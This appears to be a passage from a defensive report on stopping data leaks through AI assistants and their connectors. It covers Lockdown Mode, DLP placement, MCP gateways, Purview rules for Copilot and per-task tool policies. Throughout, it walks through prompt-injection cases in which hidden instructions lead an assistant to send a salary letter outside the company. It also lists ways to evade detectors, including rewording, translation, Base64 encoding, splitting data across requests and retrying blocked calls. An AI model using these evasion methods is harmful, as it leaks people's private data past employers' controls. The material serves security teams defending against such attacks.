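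Developers can close only the channels they know about. The Lockdown Mode flaw arose because the mode's fixed rules didn't cover every way the surrounding application could open a connection, not because the model was at fault. In March, Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) had described the same problem in the supposedly isolated system where ChatGPT runs code, which had a path to the internet.

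OpenAI warns that even with Lockdown Mode on, data may leak through apps that remain enabled, unexpected combinations of features, or new techniques. A hidden instruction in an uploaded file can still make an answer wrong.

### Who should turn it on?

Willison (2026) likes Lockdown Mode because it removes one part of the lethal trifecta without relying on a model that an attacker might fool. But he infers from the mode's existence that ChatGPT's default settings don't give robust protection against a determined attacker. OpenAI's head of security, Dane Stuckey, says the mode isn't meant for everyone, but that the protection is worth the lost features for people at higher risk because of who they are, what they work on or what data they handle.

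Both views can be right. OpenAI says that most of the attacks it knows about fail because the model refuses, and that a further check looks for private information being sent to a third party. *The Framing Gap* (2026) provides some outside support for this. ChatGPT leaked nothing in 48 valid trials, while a model that the researchers accessed directly, without the ChatGPT product, leaked in up to 100% of trials. But ZombieAgent got past the default protections from 2025, and OpenAI uses its labels to acknowledge risks that nobody has fully solved. Willison's inference therefore seems sound, though it doesn't show how likely an ordinary user is to lose data.

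OpenAI has also broadened its description of who needs the mode. In February it described a small group, such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations, and said most users didn't need it. Its current help page refers to people and organisations that "handle sensitive data", which could include a payroll clerk or a family doctor. That seems a better test, because an attacker can hide an instruction on a public web page without knowing who will ask an assistant to read it.

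The mode makes ChatGPT much less useful for tasks that need current information or access to other services. ChatGPT may miss today's news or give an old price, and it can't spend several minutes researching a question or carry out a task on a website. Personal users also lose ChatGPT's finance feature and shopping agents. Someone who wants a summary of a project brief stored in their Google Drive may have to download the file and upload it to ChatGPT. This takes longer, but a hidden instruction in the brief then can't make ChatGPT search the rest of the Drive.

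On accounts that a company doesn't manage, users can turn the mode off for one chat, for example to check a train time. But the mode doesn't affect memory, so ChatGPT might carry details from a protected chat into an unprotected one. Anyone who switches back and forth should consider turning memory off.

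## Where can data-loss prevention inspect connector traffic, and what can it recognise?

A company whose staff need ChatGPT to browse the web or send email can't close every outbound channel, but it can use data-loss prevention (DLP) to inspect what goes through the open ones. This works only if the data passes through software the company controls, in a form the software can still recognise.

In the Drive example, the contractor's hidden paragraph tells the assistant to find a salary letter and email it to an outside address. Software could inspect the data at six points.

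| Point | In the example | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Stored file | The salary letter in Drive | The file store, and the employer through the store's own controls |
| Prompt | The request for a summary | The employee's browser and device, and the assistant's maker |
| Tool call's arguments | The search for the letter, then the email containing its text | The assistant's maker, the connector and the service behind it |
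| Returned result | The letter's text | The assistant's maker, the connector and the service behind it |
| Answer | The summary | The assistant's maker, and the employee's browser and device |
| Outward request | The email on its way to the contractor | The mail service (for a loaded image, the browser; for a fetched web page, the assistant's maker) |

The leak happens in the arguments and the result, which an employer normally can't see.

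### Why the company network misses it

Many companies run data-loss prevention (DLP) on their own networks. A proxy decrypts the web traffic from each laptop, scans it and passes it on, so it can catch someone uploading a payroll file to a personal file-sharing site.

According to Anthropic's *Get started with custom connectors using remote MCP*, Claude contacts remote connectors from Anthropic's cloud, not from the user's device, even when the user is running Claude Desktop on their computer. ChatGPT's plugins and connectors likewise call out from OpenAI's network, according to OpenAI's *IP egress ranges*.

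If the employee in the example uses ChatGPT, the company's network carries only the request for a summary and the summary itself. The search for the letter goes from OpenAI to Google, the letter comes back the same way, and the email goes from OpenAI to the mail service. A proxy that decrypted all the laptop's traffic would therefore find nothing about salaries.

Anthropic's *What is MCP?* says that Claude doesn't forward users' IP addresses or IDs to MCP servers, so a server can identify a user only through OAuth. An investigator could therefore use the connected service's logs to trace a request to an account, but not to a device.

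There are two main exceptions. Some assistants, such as Claude Code, run on the user's computer and call remote connectors from there, so a company proxy can inspect those calls. Gerstenhaber and Johnson say in *How Cloudflare detects MCP traffic and helps secure it* that the network offers the widest view of remote MCP traffic. However, that view includes only calls that cross the company's network and excludes local servers, which create no network traffic.

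The other exception is a connector on a company's private network. Anthropic and OpenAI both offer tunnels that let their assistants reach such a connector without exposing it to the internet. Anthropic says that in its version, which is still a research preview, a proxy on the company's own machine decrypts each request and forwards it to the connector. The company could add a scanner there, but it would not inspect traffic to a connector for an outside service such as Google Drive.

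### Where else can a control sit?

| Place | What it can cover | When it acts | Can it block? |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the assistant | Whatever the assistant's maker exposes for inspection, such as prompts and tool results | Before the model reads the text | Yes |
| At the data source | Every request to that service, from any program | Before the service returns a file or sends a message | Yes |
| In an MCP gateway | Arguments and results of the connectors routed through it | Before a call reaches the connector, or a result reaches the assistant | Yes |
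| In the browser or device | Prompts, uploads and answers on managed computers | Before the text leaves the computer, or when the answer arrives | Yes |
| In logs | Conversations and, for some products, tool calls | Minutes or hours later | No |

Data-loss prevention (DLP) can run inside the assistant only if the assistant's maker supports it. Anthropic's *Inference hooks* (2026) describes how Claude waits while a server chosen by the employer checks each prompt and tool result. The server receives the conversation transcript before the model runs, according to Levi (2026), who writes for a security company. If the server fails, requests are blocked by default, but the employer can choose to let them through uninspected, according to Akto, which sells a DLP service for these hooks. Blocking requests stops everyone's work until the server recovers, but letting them through means that an attacker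 could avoid inspection by overloading the server.

The data source is a good place to stop the salary letter from leaking. If the employee uses the company's own mail service, that service can scan the outgoing message whether a person, an assistant or a thief with a stolen token sent it. But it can't scan data sent through a different service. Scanning what the file store returns is less useful, because the employee may have a good reason to open the letter.

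Encryption can let a person read a file without letting their assistant use it. Microsoft's assistants can return the contents of a file encrypted by a sensitivity label only if the user has permission to extract its text as well as view it. An employer could therefore let staff read a salary letter but block their assistants from using it, though staff then couldn't ask for a summary.

Software on the device is better at catching mistakes by employees. Microsoft's device controls, for example, can warn someone who pastes credit card numbers into ChatGPT, or block the paste, but they don't inspect what ChatGPT later fetches from Drive. For an assistant that runs on the device, Gerstenhaber and Johnson suggest a hook in the program itself, which can check each tool call before the program sends it, including calls to local servers. The security team would have to set up the hook separately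 in every such program employees use.

Logs arrive too late to prevent a leak. calebamcdowell's *Extending Purview Into Enterprise Claude and Enterprise ChatGPT* describes an integration that collects finished conversations on a schedule, possibly hours after the model has answered. Logs can still show what leaked and whose passwords to replace, depending on what they contain. A transcript without tool calls would show only a request for a summary and an ordinary reply.

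A company will probably need several of these controls. *Control 1.5*, a guide for financial firms that use Microsoft's products, calls partial coverage the most common DLP failure. It lists 14 places where a firm may have to configure DLP, including email, chat, devices and Copilot prompts, and warns that data leaves through whichever it misses. It gives no figures for how often this happens.

### MCP gateways

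An MCP gateway is a server that the employer manages and places between an assistant and its connectors. It gives a company a way to inspect connector traffic that would otherwise bypass its network. Cloudflare's *MCP server portals* describes one. An administrator registers the connectors with the gateway and adds the gateway to the assistant as if it were a single connector. Each call then works as follows:

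1. The assistant sends the tool call to the gateway, from its maker's cloud.
2. The gateway works out which connector the tool belongs to and attaches the right credentials.
3. It scans the arguments and either forwards the call or returns an error.
4. It scans the result before passing it back to the assistant.

The assistant's encrypted connection ends at the gateway, so the gateway can read the contents without any software on the employee's laptop. Cloudflare added data-loss prevention scanning to its gateway in March 2026. A product from Kindo can redact part of a result and withholds content it can't inspect.

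A gateway can also apply rules that don't depend on recognising sensitive text. Redpanda lets administrators restrict the values that callers may send to a tool. If a company allowed emails only to its own addresses, the salary letter couldn't reach the contractor by email, however the model worded it.

A gateway can inspect only the calls that pass through it. The assistant's built-in web browsing and the images in its answers bypass it. Connectors that employees add directly also bypass it, unless the company prevents this or the service accepts calls only from the gateway. Cloudflare's gateway can't handle a local server unless somebody first makes that server available over the web.

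Cloudflare says in a tutorial on finding unapproved MCP traffic that its DLP patterns cover only the first 1,024 bytes of a request's body. That is about 170 English words, so a password at the end of a long email could go undetected.

Cloudflare notes that an agent can retry a blocked call, and that the gateway will keep blocking it until the content no longer matches the rule. A model following a hidden instruction might therefore reword the letter until the gateway lets it through.

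The gateway can also have flaws of its own, and it holds credentials for many services. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry group, describes research on four gateway projects in which a tool's arguments could alter other parts of the request the gateway forwarded. A gateway that uses one administrator's credentials for every employee, as Cloudflare's can, may also become a confused deputy in the same way as a badly designed service account.

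### What can a detector recognise?

**Patterns** describe the format of sensitive data, such as 16 digits for a payment card. Many other numbers have 16 digits, so detectors also apply the Luhn check, a sum that card issuers build into their numbers. Take 5555 5555 5555 4444, a number that payment companies publish for testing:

1. Starting with the second digit from the right and moving left, double every second digit. These are six 5s and two 4s.
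2. If a result is over 9, subtract 9. Each 5 becomes 10 and then 1, and each 4 becomes 8. Together they make 6 × 1 + 2 × 8 = 22.
3. Add the digits that you didn't double, which are also six 5s and two 4s. They make 38.
4. The total is 22 + 38 = 60. It is a multiple of 10, so the number passes.

Whatever the first 15 digits are, exactly one last digit makes the total a multiple of 10, so one random number in ten passes. If a company's emails contain 1,000 random 16-digit order numbers, about 100 of them will look like valid card numbers. Detectors can reduce these false alarms by also looking for nearby words such as "expiry".

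**Exact matching** looks for particular values, such as the account numbers of a company's customers. The company stores a hash of each number, so the scanner doesn't need a readable customer list. The scanner hashes each number it finds in the traffic and checks whether the result matches a stored hash. Exact matching rarely raises a false alarm, but it recognises only the records the company has loaded. Plain hashes protect short numbers badly. There are only a billion possible nine-digit numbers, so a thief who stole the stored hashes could hash them all and see which ones matched. Mixing a secret key into each hash prevents this, as long as the thief doesn't have the key.

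**Document fingerprints** extend the idea to longer texts. One method hashes every run of, say, eight consecutive words in a confidential document and looks for the same runs elsewhere. A 40-word paragraph contains 33 such runs. Changing one word in the middle breaks eight of them, and the remaining 25 are still plenty for a match. But changing every eighth word, five words in total, breaks all 33.

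**Trained classifiers** learn from examples to recognise types of document, such as contracts or medical records, so they can identify a contract that nobody has registered in advance. Their results are less certain than an exact match, and they may not distinguish a confidential contract from a template on a public website.

With **sensitivity labels**, the scanner can read a label such as "Confidential" that a person or program has already put on the file, so it doesn't have to recognise sensitive text. But many connectors return a file's text to the model, and the label protects that text only if the connector passes the label on and the assistant keeps track of it.

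### How rewriting defeats content matching

A language model can change every word of a text while keeping its meaning. Suppose the letter says that an employee's salary will rise to €84,000. There are several ways in which the model could send this out without the original wording:

- **Summarising:** the message says that she will earn "a little over eighty thousand".
- **Translating:** it gives the whole sentence in German, with the number spelled out.
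- **Re-encoding:** it writes 84000 in Base64, a common way of representing data as text, which gives "ODQwMDA=".
- **Splitting:** it puts "84" in one web request and "000" in the next.

A fingerprint of the letter matches none of these, and neither does a search for "84,000". Splitting also defeats the Luhn check, which needs the full card number. Defenders can decode Base64 and join up successive requests, but an attacker can ask for a different encoding each time. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) makes this point about the numbers that make up an AI model, noting that filters can flag text that looks statistically odd, but an attacker can encode data in text that looks natural.

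None of this requires an attacker. An employee may ask for a summary of a confidential report, then paste the rewritten text into an email to a customer.

### What have tests found?

In *AgentLeak*, El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026) measured how much each type of detector misses. They gave groups of AI agents tasks in healthcare, finance, law and business, along with sensitive records that the tasks mostly didn't need. Some records contained unique markers that were easy to search for. The researchers then tested their detectors on 1,000 excerpts from the agents' activity.

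Searching for the markers found 8% of the leaks. Adding patterns for formats such as card numbers and diagnosis codes raised this to 18%. With a language model that judged whether a text revealed a record's meaning, the combined system found 93%, with false alarms on 4.8% of the harmless excerpts. In the main experiment, the model found 82% of the detected leaks, all of which the markers and patterns had missed.

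In most of these leaks, agents shared more with each other than they needed to, and the paper has no separate results for deliberately disguised data. The 93% figure may therefore be too high when an attacker asks the model to encode what it sends. If the detector is itself a language model, instructions in the text it reads can also mislead it.

*Observable Channels, Not Just Storage* (2026) found a much smaller gap. It counted 88 leaks that included an exact match and 12 that revealed something useful without one. One of the 12 revealed only part of a secret. Exact matching seems to miss far more when the model describes the data than when it copies it.

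*LLM-Redactor* (Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues, 2026) tested software that removes sensitive details from a prompt before it reaches an AI company. The test used 1,300 invented prompts and counted a detail as leaked if at least four consecutive characters of it remained. The table shows the share of details that leaked.

| Type of text | Patterns only | Patterns plus name recognition |
|---|---|---|
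| Personal details | 81.2% | 15.3% |
| Passwords, keys and other settings | 52.1% | 31.8% |
| Company source code | 90.5% | 58.5% |
| Descriptions that identify someone indirectly | 100% | 95.0% |

Patterns alone caught every email address but none of the people's names, because names have no fixed format. Software that recognises names caught many of them. It missed about 80% of employee numbers until the researchers added one pattern for the format, after which it caught them all. A company can add patterns for its own customer and project numbers with little effort.

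Indirect descriptions were much harder. A phrase such as "the finance chief whose wife works for our competitor" contains no name or number to remove. A second model rewrote 20 of these prompts, and a small judge model classified all 20 rewrites as still identifying the person or organisation. Some of those classifications may have been false positives, but the result is plausible because the prompts are about the relationship itself.

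Redaction took under 30 milliseconds per prompt, while rewriting added about two seconds and made the answers worse. In a test with 50 prompts containing personal details, a judge model rated the answer to the original prompt above the answer to the rewritten one 78% of the time.

### Why most alerts are false

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when leaks are rare. Suppose a company's assistants make 100,000 tool calls a day and 10 of them leak data. A detector finds 95% of leaks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless calls.

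- It catches 0.95 × 10 = 9.5 leaks.
- It wrongly flags 0.01 × 99,990 ≈ 1,000 harmless calls.
- Only 9.5 of about 1,009 alerts are real, which is 0.94%.

Checking every alert at three minutes each would take about 50 hours a day, which is more than six people's full working time. Blocking the flagged calls automatically would interrupt about 1,000 legitimate tasks a day, or one per person every two days in a company with 2,000 employees. At that rate, employees might tolerate being asked to confirm each flagged call, but after a hundred false alarms many would approve a real leak too.

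The next table applies the rates measured by El Yagoubi and colleagues to the same 100,000 calls. The results are only a rough guide because those rates are for excerpts of agents' activity, not individual tool calls.

| Detector | Leaks caught, out of 10 | False alarms | Alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| The imaginary detector | 9.5 | 1,000 | 0.94% |
| Markers and patterns | 1.8 | 200 | 0.89% |
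| Markers, patterns and a language model | 9.3 | 4,800 | 0.19% |

In the researchers' test, 95% of the combined system's alerts were correct. The detector is the same here, but the published rates imply that about half of the test excerpts contained leaks, compared with one call in 10,000 here. Most alerts would still be false if the language model were stricter. At the strictest setting tested, it wrongly flagged 1.2% of harmless excerpts and missed 21% of leaks, which would mean about 1,200 false alarms a day and 8 leaks caught.

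A high headline score can hide this problem. *Network-Level Guardrails against Supply-Chain Vulnerabilities in Agentic Systems* (2026) tested ways of spotting malicious tools from their network traffic. One detector scored 0.974 out of 1 on F1, a measure that combines the share of attacks found with the share of alerts that are correct. It flagged everything, which earns that score only if about 95% of the test data is malicious. On the 100,000 calls above, the same detector would score 0.0002. Leading models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, found many of the attacks but also raised many false alarms.

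Checking fewer calls helps more than slightly improving the detector. Suppose only 2,000 of the 100,000 calls send anything outside the company, and all 10 leaks are among them. If the imaginary detector checks only those calls, it raises about 20 false alarms and 9.5 real alerts, so nearly a third of its alerts are real. To limit checks this way, the company has to know which calls an outsider can observe, and it would miss leaks through channels it has overlooked.

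A company can also plant fake records, such as an invented customer with a unique account number, and watch for them in outgoing traffic. Nobody has a legitimate reason to send such a record to an outsider, so a single alert is worth investigating. El Yagoubi and colleagues' markers worked similarly and caused no false alarms, but detected only 8% of the leaks.

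## What do the data-loss-prevention controls on today's assistants cover?

Microsoft has built data-loss prevention into Microsoft 365 Copilot, so some checks run before the model reads a file or email. Employers configure them in Purview, Microsoft's product for data protection and compliance. Purview has four rules for Copilot:

- **The label rule** keeps Copilot from using files and emails that carry a chosen sensitivity label.
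- **The prompt rule** stops Copilot from answering when the user types sensitive data, such as a passport number.
- **The web-search rule** lets Copilot answer such a prompt but stops it from searching the web.
- **The external-email rule** keeps Copilot from using email sent by people outside the organisation.

### One request through Copilot

Suppose a manager asks Copilot to summarise a project brief and the emails about it, then compare the brief's prices with competitors' prices online. The brief is in SharePoint. With all four rules on, they affect the request at different points:

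1. **The prompt.** Purview checks the words the manager typed. If they include a customer's passport number, the prompt rule blocks the whole request, and Copilot searches neither the company's data nor the web.
2. **The company's data.** Copilot searches only what the manager has permission to open. It leaves out email from outside senders and the content of anything with a blocked label.
3. **The web.** If the company has chosen the web-search rule for passport numbers instead of the prompt rule, Copilot skips the competitors' prices and answers from the company's own data.
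4. **The answer.** None of the four rules checks the answer, or the links and images in it.

EchoLeak sent data out through an image in the answer. These rules could stop a similar attack only before that step, by excluding the attacker's email or the confidential file.

### What the label rule covers

Microsoft introduced the label rule in November 2024, and its *MC1105017* (2025) announced general release for June and July 2025. The rule first covered files, and later that summer Microsoft extended it to emails sent on or after January 1, 2025. It doesn't cover calendar invitations, and the documentation lists no support for Teams chat messages.

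The rule covers only files that can carry a sensitivity label, such as Office documents and PDFs, and that are stored in SharePoint or OneDrive. Microsoft's *DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files* explains that Copilot used a file's SharePoint or OneDrive address to look up its label, so it couldn't find the label of a file on a laptop. Microsoft changed the design so that Word, Excel and PowerPoint pass the label on themselves. Microsoft's *MC1234661* (2026) scheduled the change for mid-April, but in June the documentation still listed only SharePoint and OneDrive as supported. A company that depends on the extension to local files should test it with a labelled file on a local disk.

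Copilot doesn't use the contents of a blocked file, but it can still cite the file as a source, and a title such as "Redundancies in the Leeds office" reveals sensitive information by itself. Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) describes a test with a labelled email about an invented "Project Bunny". Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference to the project but couldn't disclose the content.

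If someone opens a blocked file in Word, Excel or PowerPoint, Copilot's features in that program switch off. Microsoft notes that the program checks the label when the file opens, so if someone adds a label while the file is open, the rule doesn't apply until they reopen it.

The label rule doesn't cover unlabelled files, so if staff have labelled only 1,500 of a company's 2,000 confidential files, Copilot can still use the other 500. Windows Forum's *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails* (2026) reports that Microsoft plans a rule for Cowork, its agent for longer tasks, that would exclude files and emails Purview has already classified as sensitive, even if they have no label. Microsoft estimates that it will release the rule in January 2027.

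The rule also needs a premium licence. Bertram (2026), in *Stop Copilot Summarizing Confidential Files with Purview DLP*, lists the E5 plans and some add-ons as qualifying, and warns that a company with only the cheaper E3 plan and Copilot can't use the rule. For a small number of very sensitive files, he describes encryption that denies the right to extract text. This works in places the DLP rule doesn't reach, but it also stops readers from copying text from the file.

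### What the prompt and web-search rules check

Both rules use "sensitive information types", Purview's detectors for data such as card numbers and national insurance numbers. A company can add its own detectors.

Both rules check only what the user types. Microsoft states that DLP can't scan files that users upload with a prompt. An employee can therefore get a summary of an uploaded spreadsheet of 5,000 card numbers, even though the assistant won't answer a prompt with a single customer's card number typed into it. *Microsoft Purview Ignite 2026* (Hoitingh, 2026) reports that uploaded files were still not scanned on December 1, and that linked files aren't scanned either. Microsoft has announced scanning for attachments, and most of the features it announced at its November conference are due to reach preview in January 2027.

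The prompt rule entered preview in November 2025. Microsoft's *RM515945* (2025), an entry in the company's public roadmap, listed it as rolling out for general use by March 2026, though the documentation still called it a preview. Microsoft's *MC1181998* (2025) says customers get a ready-made policy in simulation mode, which blocks nothing but records what the rule would have blocked.

The web-search rule is less disruptive. An employee who asks about a customer by account number may need an answer from the company's own records, and only the web search would send the number outside the company. According to Microsoft's *MC1263277* (2026), the general release starts in late May, and an administrator must opt in.

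Neither rule protects much against prompt injection. The manager types nothing sensitive in the request. If Copilot then reads a customer's account number in the brief and puts it in a web search, the web-search rule doesn't apply, because the number came from a file. An attacker could cause the same search deliberately by hiding an instruction in the brief. These rules mainly protect against employees typing something they shouldn't.

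### Keeping outsiders' email out

The external-email rule keeps untrusted text out of Copilot, whereas DLP has usually kept private data inside the organisation. Microsoft's documentation gives prompt injection as a reason to use the rule. It checks whether the sender's domain is one the organisation has registered as its own. If it isn't, Copilot can't summarise the email, cite it or use it in an answer, although the employee can still read it in Outlook.

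The rule doesn't inspect the email's text, so an attacker can't get past it by disguising an instruction as an ordinary message, as EchoLeak did with Microsoft's classifier. If the rule works as documented, it should exclude the emails that started EchoLeak and the three ReLeak attacks. In the earlier example of an assistant with files, web fetching and email, it would remove one of three untrusted sources and reduce the possible routes from 12 to 8.

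The remaining routes start with shared files and web pages. An instruction can also come from an internal email address. An attacker who has taken over an employee's mailbox would pass the check on the sender's address, and a colleague who forwards a client's message without reading it closely presumably would too.

The rule makes Copilot much less useful to anyone who works with customers. A salesperson couldn't ask it what a client had agreed to last week unless a colleague's reply mentioned it. This may be why Microsoft leaves the rule off by default. The rule has been in preview since June 2026, and Microsoft has postponed its general release from January to June 2027 (*MC1301714*, 2026).

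When a rule excludes something, Copilot shows the user a notice that an organisational policy restricted some of the content. Before July 2026, the wording of the notice varied from rule to rule, according to Microsoft's *MC1441773* (2026). The notice matters most for the external-email rule, because a project summary that left out the client's emails without any notice could mislead the reader.

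### Agents and third-party connectors

| Rule | What it checks | Agents | Data from third-party connectors | Before an administrator acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | Labelled files in SharePoint and OneDrive, and emails sent since January 1, 2025 | Copilot's prebuilt agents | Not covered | Off |
| Prompt | Typed text | Copilot's prebuilt agents | Not checked | Simulation only |
| Web search | Typed text | Copilot Studio agents published to Microsoft 365 Copilot | Not checked | Off |
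| External email | The sender's domain | None listed | Not covered | Off |

The column on connectors follows from what the rules check. A contract that Copilot fetches from Google Drive isn't in SharePoint or OneDrive, so the label rule doesn't apply to it, even if someone has labeled it "Confidential" there. A customer's Zendesk ticket is untrusted text from an outsider, like a customer's email, but the external-email rule doesn't exclude it.

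Microsoft has been extending Purview's data-loss-prevention (DLP) coverage to its own agents. Hoitingh (2026), in *Things to Know About Microsoft Purview*, reports that it expanded to Cowork in the autumn of 2026.

Agents that a company builds in Copilot Studio, along with their connectors, are managed through a separate product, Power Platform. An administrator sorts connectors into "Business", "Non-Business" and "Blocked", and an agent can't use "Business" and "Non-Business" connectors together. This can prevent the lethal trifecta, for example if the customer database is in one group and a social media connector is in the other. The control doesn't inspect the data itself. *Control 1.5* advises financial firms to block the "HTTP Webhook" connector for their most sensitive agents, because it can send data to a web address without a login. For calls that require a login, an administrator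 can list the permitted addresses, but that feature is still in preview.

Power Platform applies its policies to Copilot Studio agents automatically, and a company can't exempt an agent from a policy that covers it. But a change in Purview has no effect in Power Platform, and vice versa, so an administrator who blocks "Confidential" files in Purview can't assume that a custom agent will follow the same rule.

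### The labelled-email fault of early 2026

For at least two weeks in early 2026, Copilot Chat could summarise emails labelled confidential, even at companies that had set up the label rule to prevent this. Microsoft tracked the fault as CW1226324 and blamed a "code issue" that let Copilot access labelled items in the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Other folders don't seem to have been affected.

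| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| January 21 | Customers first reported the fault |
| February 3 | Microsoft issued an alert, and began deploying a fix within three hours of logging the fault |
| February 10 | Microsoft said the fix was still rolling out |
| February 20 | The fix had reached most affected customers |

The fault may have started before January 21. The Stack couldn't establish whether that date marked a faulty update or only the first complaint. No date is given for the last stage of the fix, but Microsoft later told The Stack that it had updated enterprise customers worldwide. TechInformed notes that Microsoft didn't disclose how many organisations or emails were involved.

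Microsoft argued that nobody saw anything they weren't already allowed to see. This is a fair point, because the user had written the emails and Copilot showed them only to that user. Microsoft also said that its data protection policies had "remained intact", which is hard to reconcile with Copilot's failure to apply the label rule. Companies use that rule to keep text away from the model even when the user may read it. Once a confidential email is in the model's context, a hidden instruction in another message could cause the assistant to send it out. Nobody has reported that this happened.

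Many customers probably didn't know about the fault while it lasted. The first alert described it only as Copilot "improperly summarizing email messages", and few people noticed the alert until BleepingComputer reported on it two weeks later. Office365ITPros points out that Sent Items is an obvious folder to test, since confidential messages regularly end up there. Customers can run this test themselves by putting a labelled email with an invented project name in each folder and asking Copilot about the project every month or so.

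### ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini

Purview also supports ChatGPT Enterprise and Claude Enterprise, but mostly by keeping records. It can store prompts and responses in an audit log, search them for sensitive data, and preserve them for a legal case. It collects conversations only after they finish, so it can't block anything. The four Copilot rules don't apply to these assistants.

Microsoft says the log records prompts and responses and can include references to the Microsoft 365 files that an assistant opened. Microsoft doesn't mention the arguments or results of calls to other connectors. An employer that needs those records can ask the assistant to fetch a test file through a connector, then check whether the call and the file's text appear in the log.

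An employer that wants to block data in real time has to do so before the data reaches the assistant. On a page for a February 2026 event by Microsoft's Emily Perina, a customer asked whether a sensitivity label could stop someone uploading a document to ChatGPT or Gemini. Erica Toelle, also of Microsoft, replied that a label doesn't block the upload. If the label encrypts the file, the assistant can't read it. A separate policy on the employee's computer can block the upload. Microsoft is also previewing checks in its Edge browser for prompts to ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek.

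Claude Enterprise customers can also use Anthropic's inference hooks, which check tool results as well as prompts and can keep a salary letter from a Google Drive connector out of the context. But the check happens before the model runs, so it may come too late to block what the model writes next. If the model calls an email tool, the hook would probably receive the email's text only on the following turn, after the connector had sent it.

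For Gemini, Purview relies on what it can detect in the employee's browser. Companies with Gemini in Google Workspace can use Google's own DLP rules for Drive, which can stop people from downloading, printing or copying a sensitive file. Gemini then can't draw on that file when it answers those people. Like Copilot's label rule, this keeps the text out of the assistant's context, but only if the company has identified the file as sensitive.

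| Assistant | What can block in real time | Does it inspect connector traffic? |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Purview's four rules | No, for third-party connectors |
| ChatGPT Enterprise | Controls on the employee's computer or browser | No |
| Claude Enterprise | The same controls, and inference hooks | Hooks check results before the model reads them |
| Gemini in Workspace | The same controls, and Google's restrictions on Drive files | No, though the restrictions keep some Drive files out |

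With any of these assistants, an MCP gateway can inspect calls to the connectors that the company is able to route through it.

### A worked policy for one company

Suppose an engineering firm with 300 employees keeps its files in SharePoint, chats in Teams and uses Outlook for email. It has Microsoft 365 Copilot with the licences for all four rules, and mainly wants to protect salary letters, client contracts and its customers' bank details.

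The firm needs at least two policies, because a Purview policy that covers Copilot can't cover anything else. The first three rows below go in the Copilot policy as separate rules. The remaining rows cover outgoing email, Teams and staff computers.

| Rule | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot can't use anything labelled "Confidential" | A labelled salary letter in SharePoint | An unlabelled copy, or the same salary in a Teams message |
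| Copilot doesn't answer prompts with bank details | An account number that an employee types | A spreadsheet of account numbers that an employee uploads |
| Copilot can't use email from outside senders | A hidden instruction in a stranger's email | The same instruction in a file that a contractor edits |
| Outlook blocks outgoing email with a "Confidential" attachment or bank details | A salary letter attached to an email, whoever or whatever sends it | A message that says she earns "a little over eighty thousand" |
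| Teams blocks messages with bank details to outside guests | An account number pasted into a shared channel | A contract's terms described in ordinary words |
| Staff computers block uploads of "Confidential" files to ChatGPT and Gemini | A contract dragged into a ChatGPT window | The same upload from an employee's own phone |

The firm leaves out the web-search rule because the prompt rule already blocks the same data. If accounts staff complain that they can't ask Copilot about a customer's payment, the firm could replace the prompt rule with the web-search rule for bank details. Copilot would then answer from internal records without sending the bank details to a search engine.

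Before enforcing the Copilot rules, the firm runs them in simulation for a few weeks to see how much ordinary work they would interrupt. It also saves Copilot's answers to a few test prompts so it can repeat the prompts afterwards and compare the answers. A change can take up to four hours to reach Copilot, so a rule tested right after it is switched on may wrongly appear to have failed.

Suppose a contractor wants an employee's salary letter. The contractor emails a hidden instruction to a manager, but the external-email rule keeps it out of Copilot. The contractor then puts the same instruction in the project brief, which the firm has shared with outside partners. When a manager asks Copilot to summarize the brief, Copilot reads the instruction and searches for the letter. If the letter has its label, Copilot can't use the contents, and the contractor learns at most its title.

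If the personnel department forgot to label the letter, Copilot can read it. The prompt rule finds nothing because the manager typed only a request for a summary. If Copilot's answer then contains an image whose address includes the salary, none of the firm's six rules checks it. The salary stays private only if Microsoft has blocked that outbound channel.

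## Can software outside the model check every call and follow the data?

The engineering firm's six rules fail in the last case partly because none of them depends on what the manager asked for or what else Copilot has read. Researchers have built software that uses both. It runs between the model and its tools and can block a call regardless of the model's output.

These checks run outside the model because training and filters make prompt injection rarer but don't rule it out. In November 2026, *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* reported that none of the models it tested was fully robust to attacks that other AI models kept revising.

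One of the two main approaches compares each tool call with a policy written for the current task. The other, information-flow control, tracks where data came from and restricts where it, or anything derived from it, may go.

### A policy for each task

Fixed scopes and administrator settings have to permit everything a user might need on any day. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe a system that writes a much narrower policy for each request. A policy is a list of rules, and each rule allows or forbids one tool under certain conditions. For example:

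`allow send_slack_msg when to = "alice"`

In their example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list in an email. The list calls for a summary of 20 recent emails, sent to the user's own Slack account, "alice". One of those emails contains a hidden instruction to forward the inbox to an outsider. By then the policy treats the agent's calls as follows:

| Tool call | Matching rule | Result |
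|---|---|---|
| Read the 20 most recent emails | Allow reading if the number is 20 | Allowed |
| Send the summary to "alice" on Slack | Allow sending if the recipient is "alice" | Allowed |
| Send the summary to anyone else on Slack | None | Refused |
| Email the inbox to the outsider | None | Refused |

Progent blocks any call that no rule allows, and a "forbid" rule overrides an "allow" rule. When it blocks a call, it sends the model an error message explaining why, so the model can continue with the user's task.

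A language model writes the first policy from the user's request, before the agent reads anything an outsider could have written. In the example, this policy allows only a search for the to-do email. The policy has to change once the agent reads the list, and an attacker could try to influence the change. Progent therefore uses a solver, a program for solving logic problems, to compare the old and new policies. If the new policy allows nothing the old one blocked, it takes effect automatically. Otherwise it needs approval, either from a person or from a setting that accepts or rejects all such requests. In one test, only 6% of the updates needed approval.

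Approval is the weak point, because a genuine to-do list and a malicious one can lead to the same request for more permissions. A person who approves everything loses much of the protection.

### Permissions for data, and tools that appear only when needed

Progent's rules apply to tools, so a company needs several rules if several tools can reach the same calendar. *AC4A* (2026) attaches permissions to the data instead. It arranges data in a hierarchy and applies the same permissions whether an agent uses a service's programming interface or clicks through its website. Its case studies include Outlook Calendar and the travel site Expedia. Somebody still has to decide which permissions AC4A should enforce.

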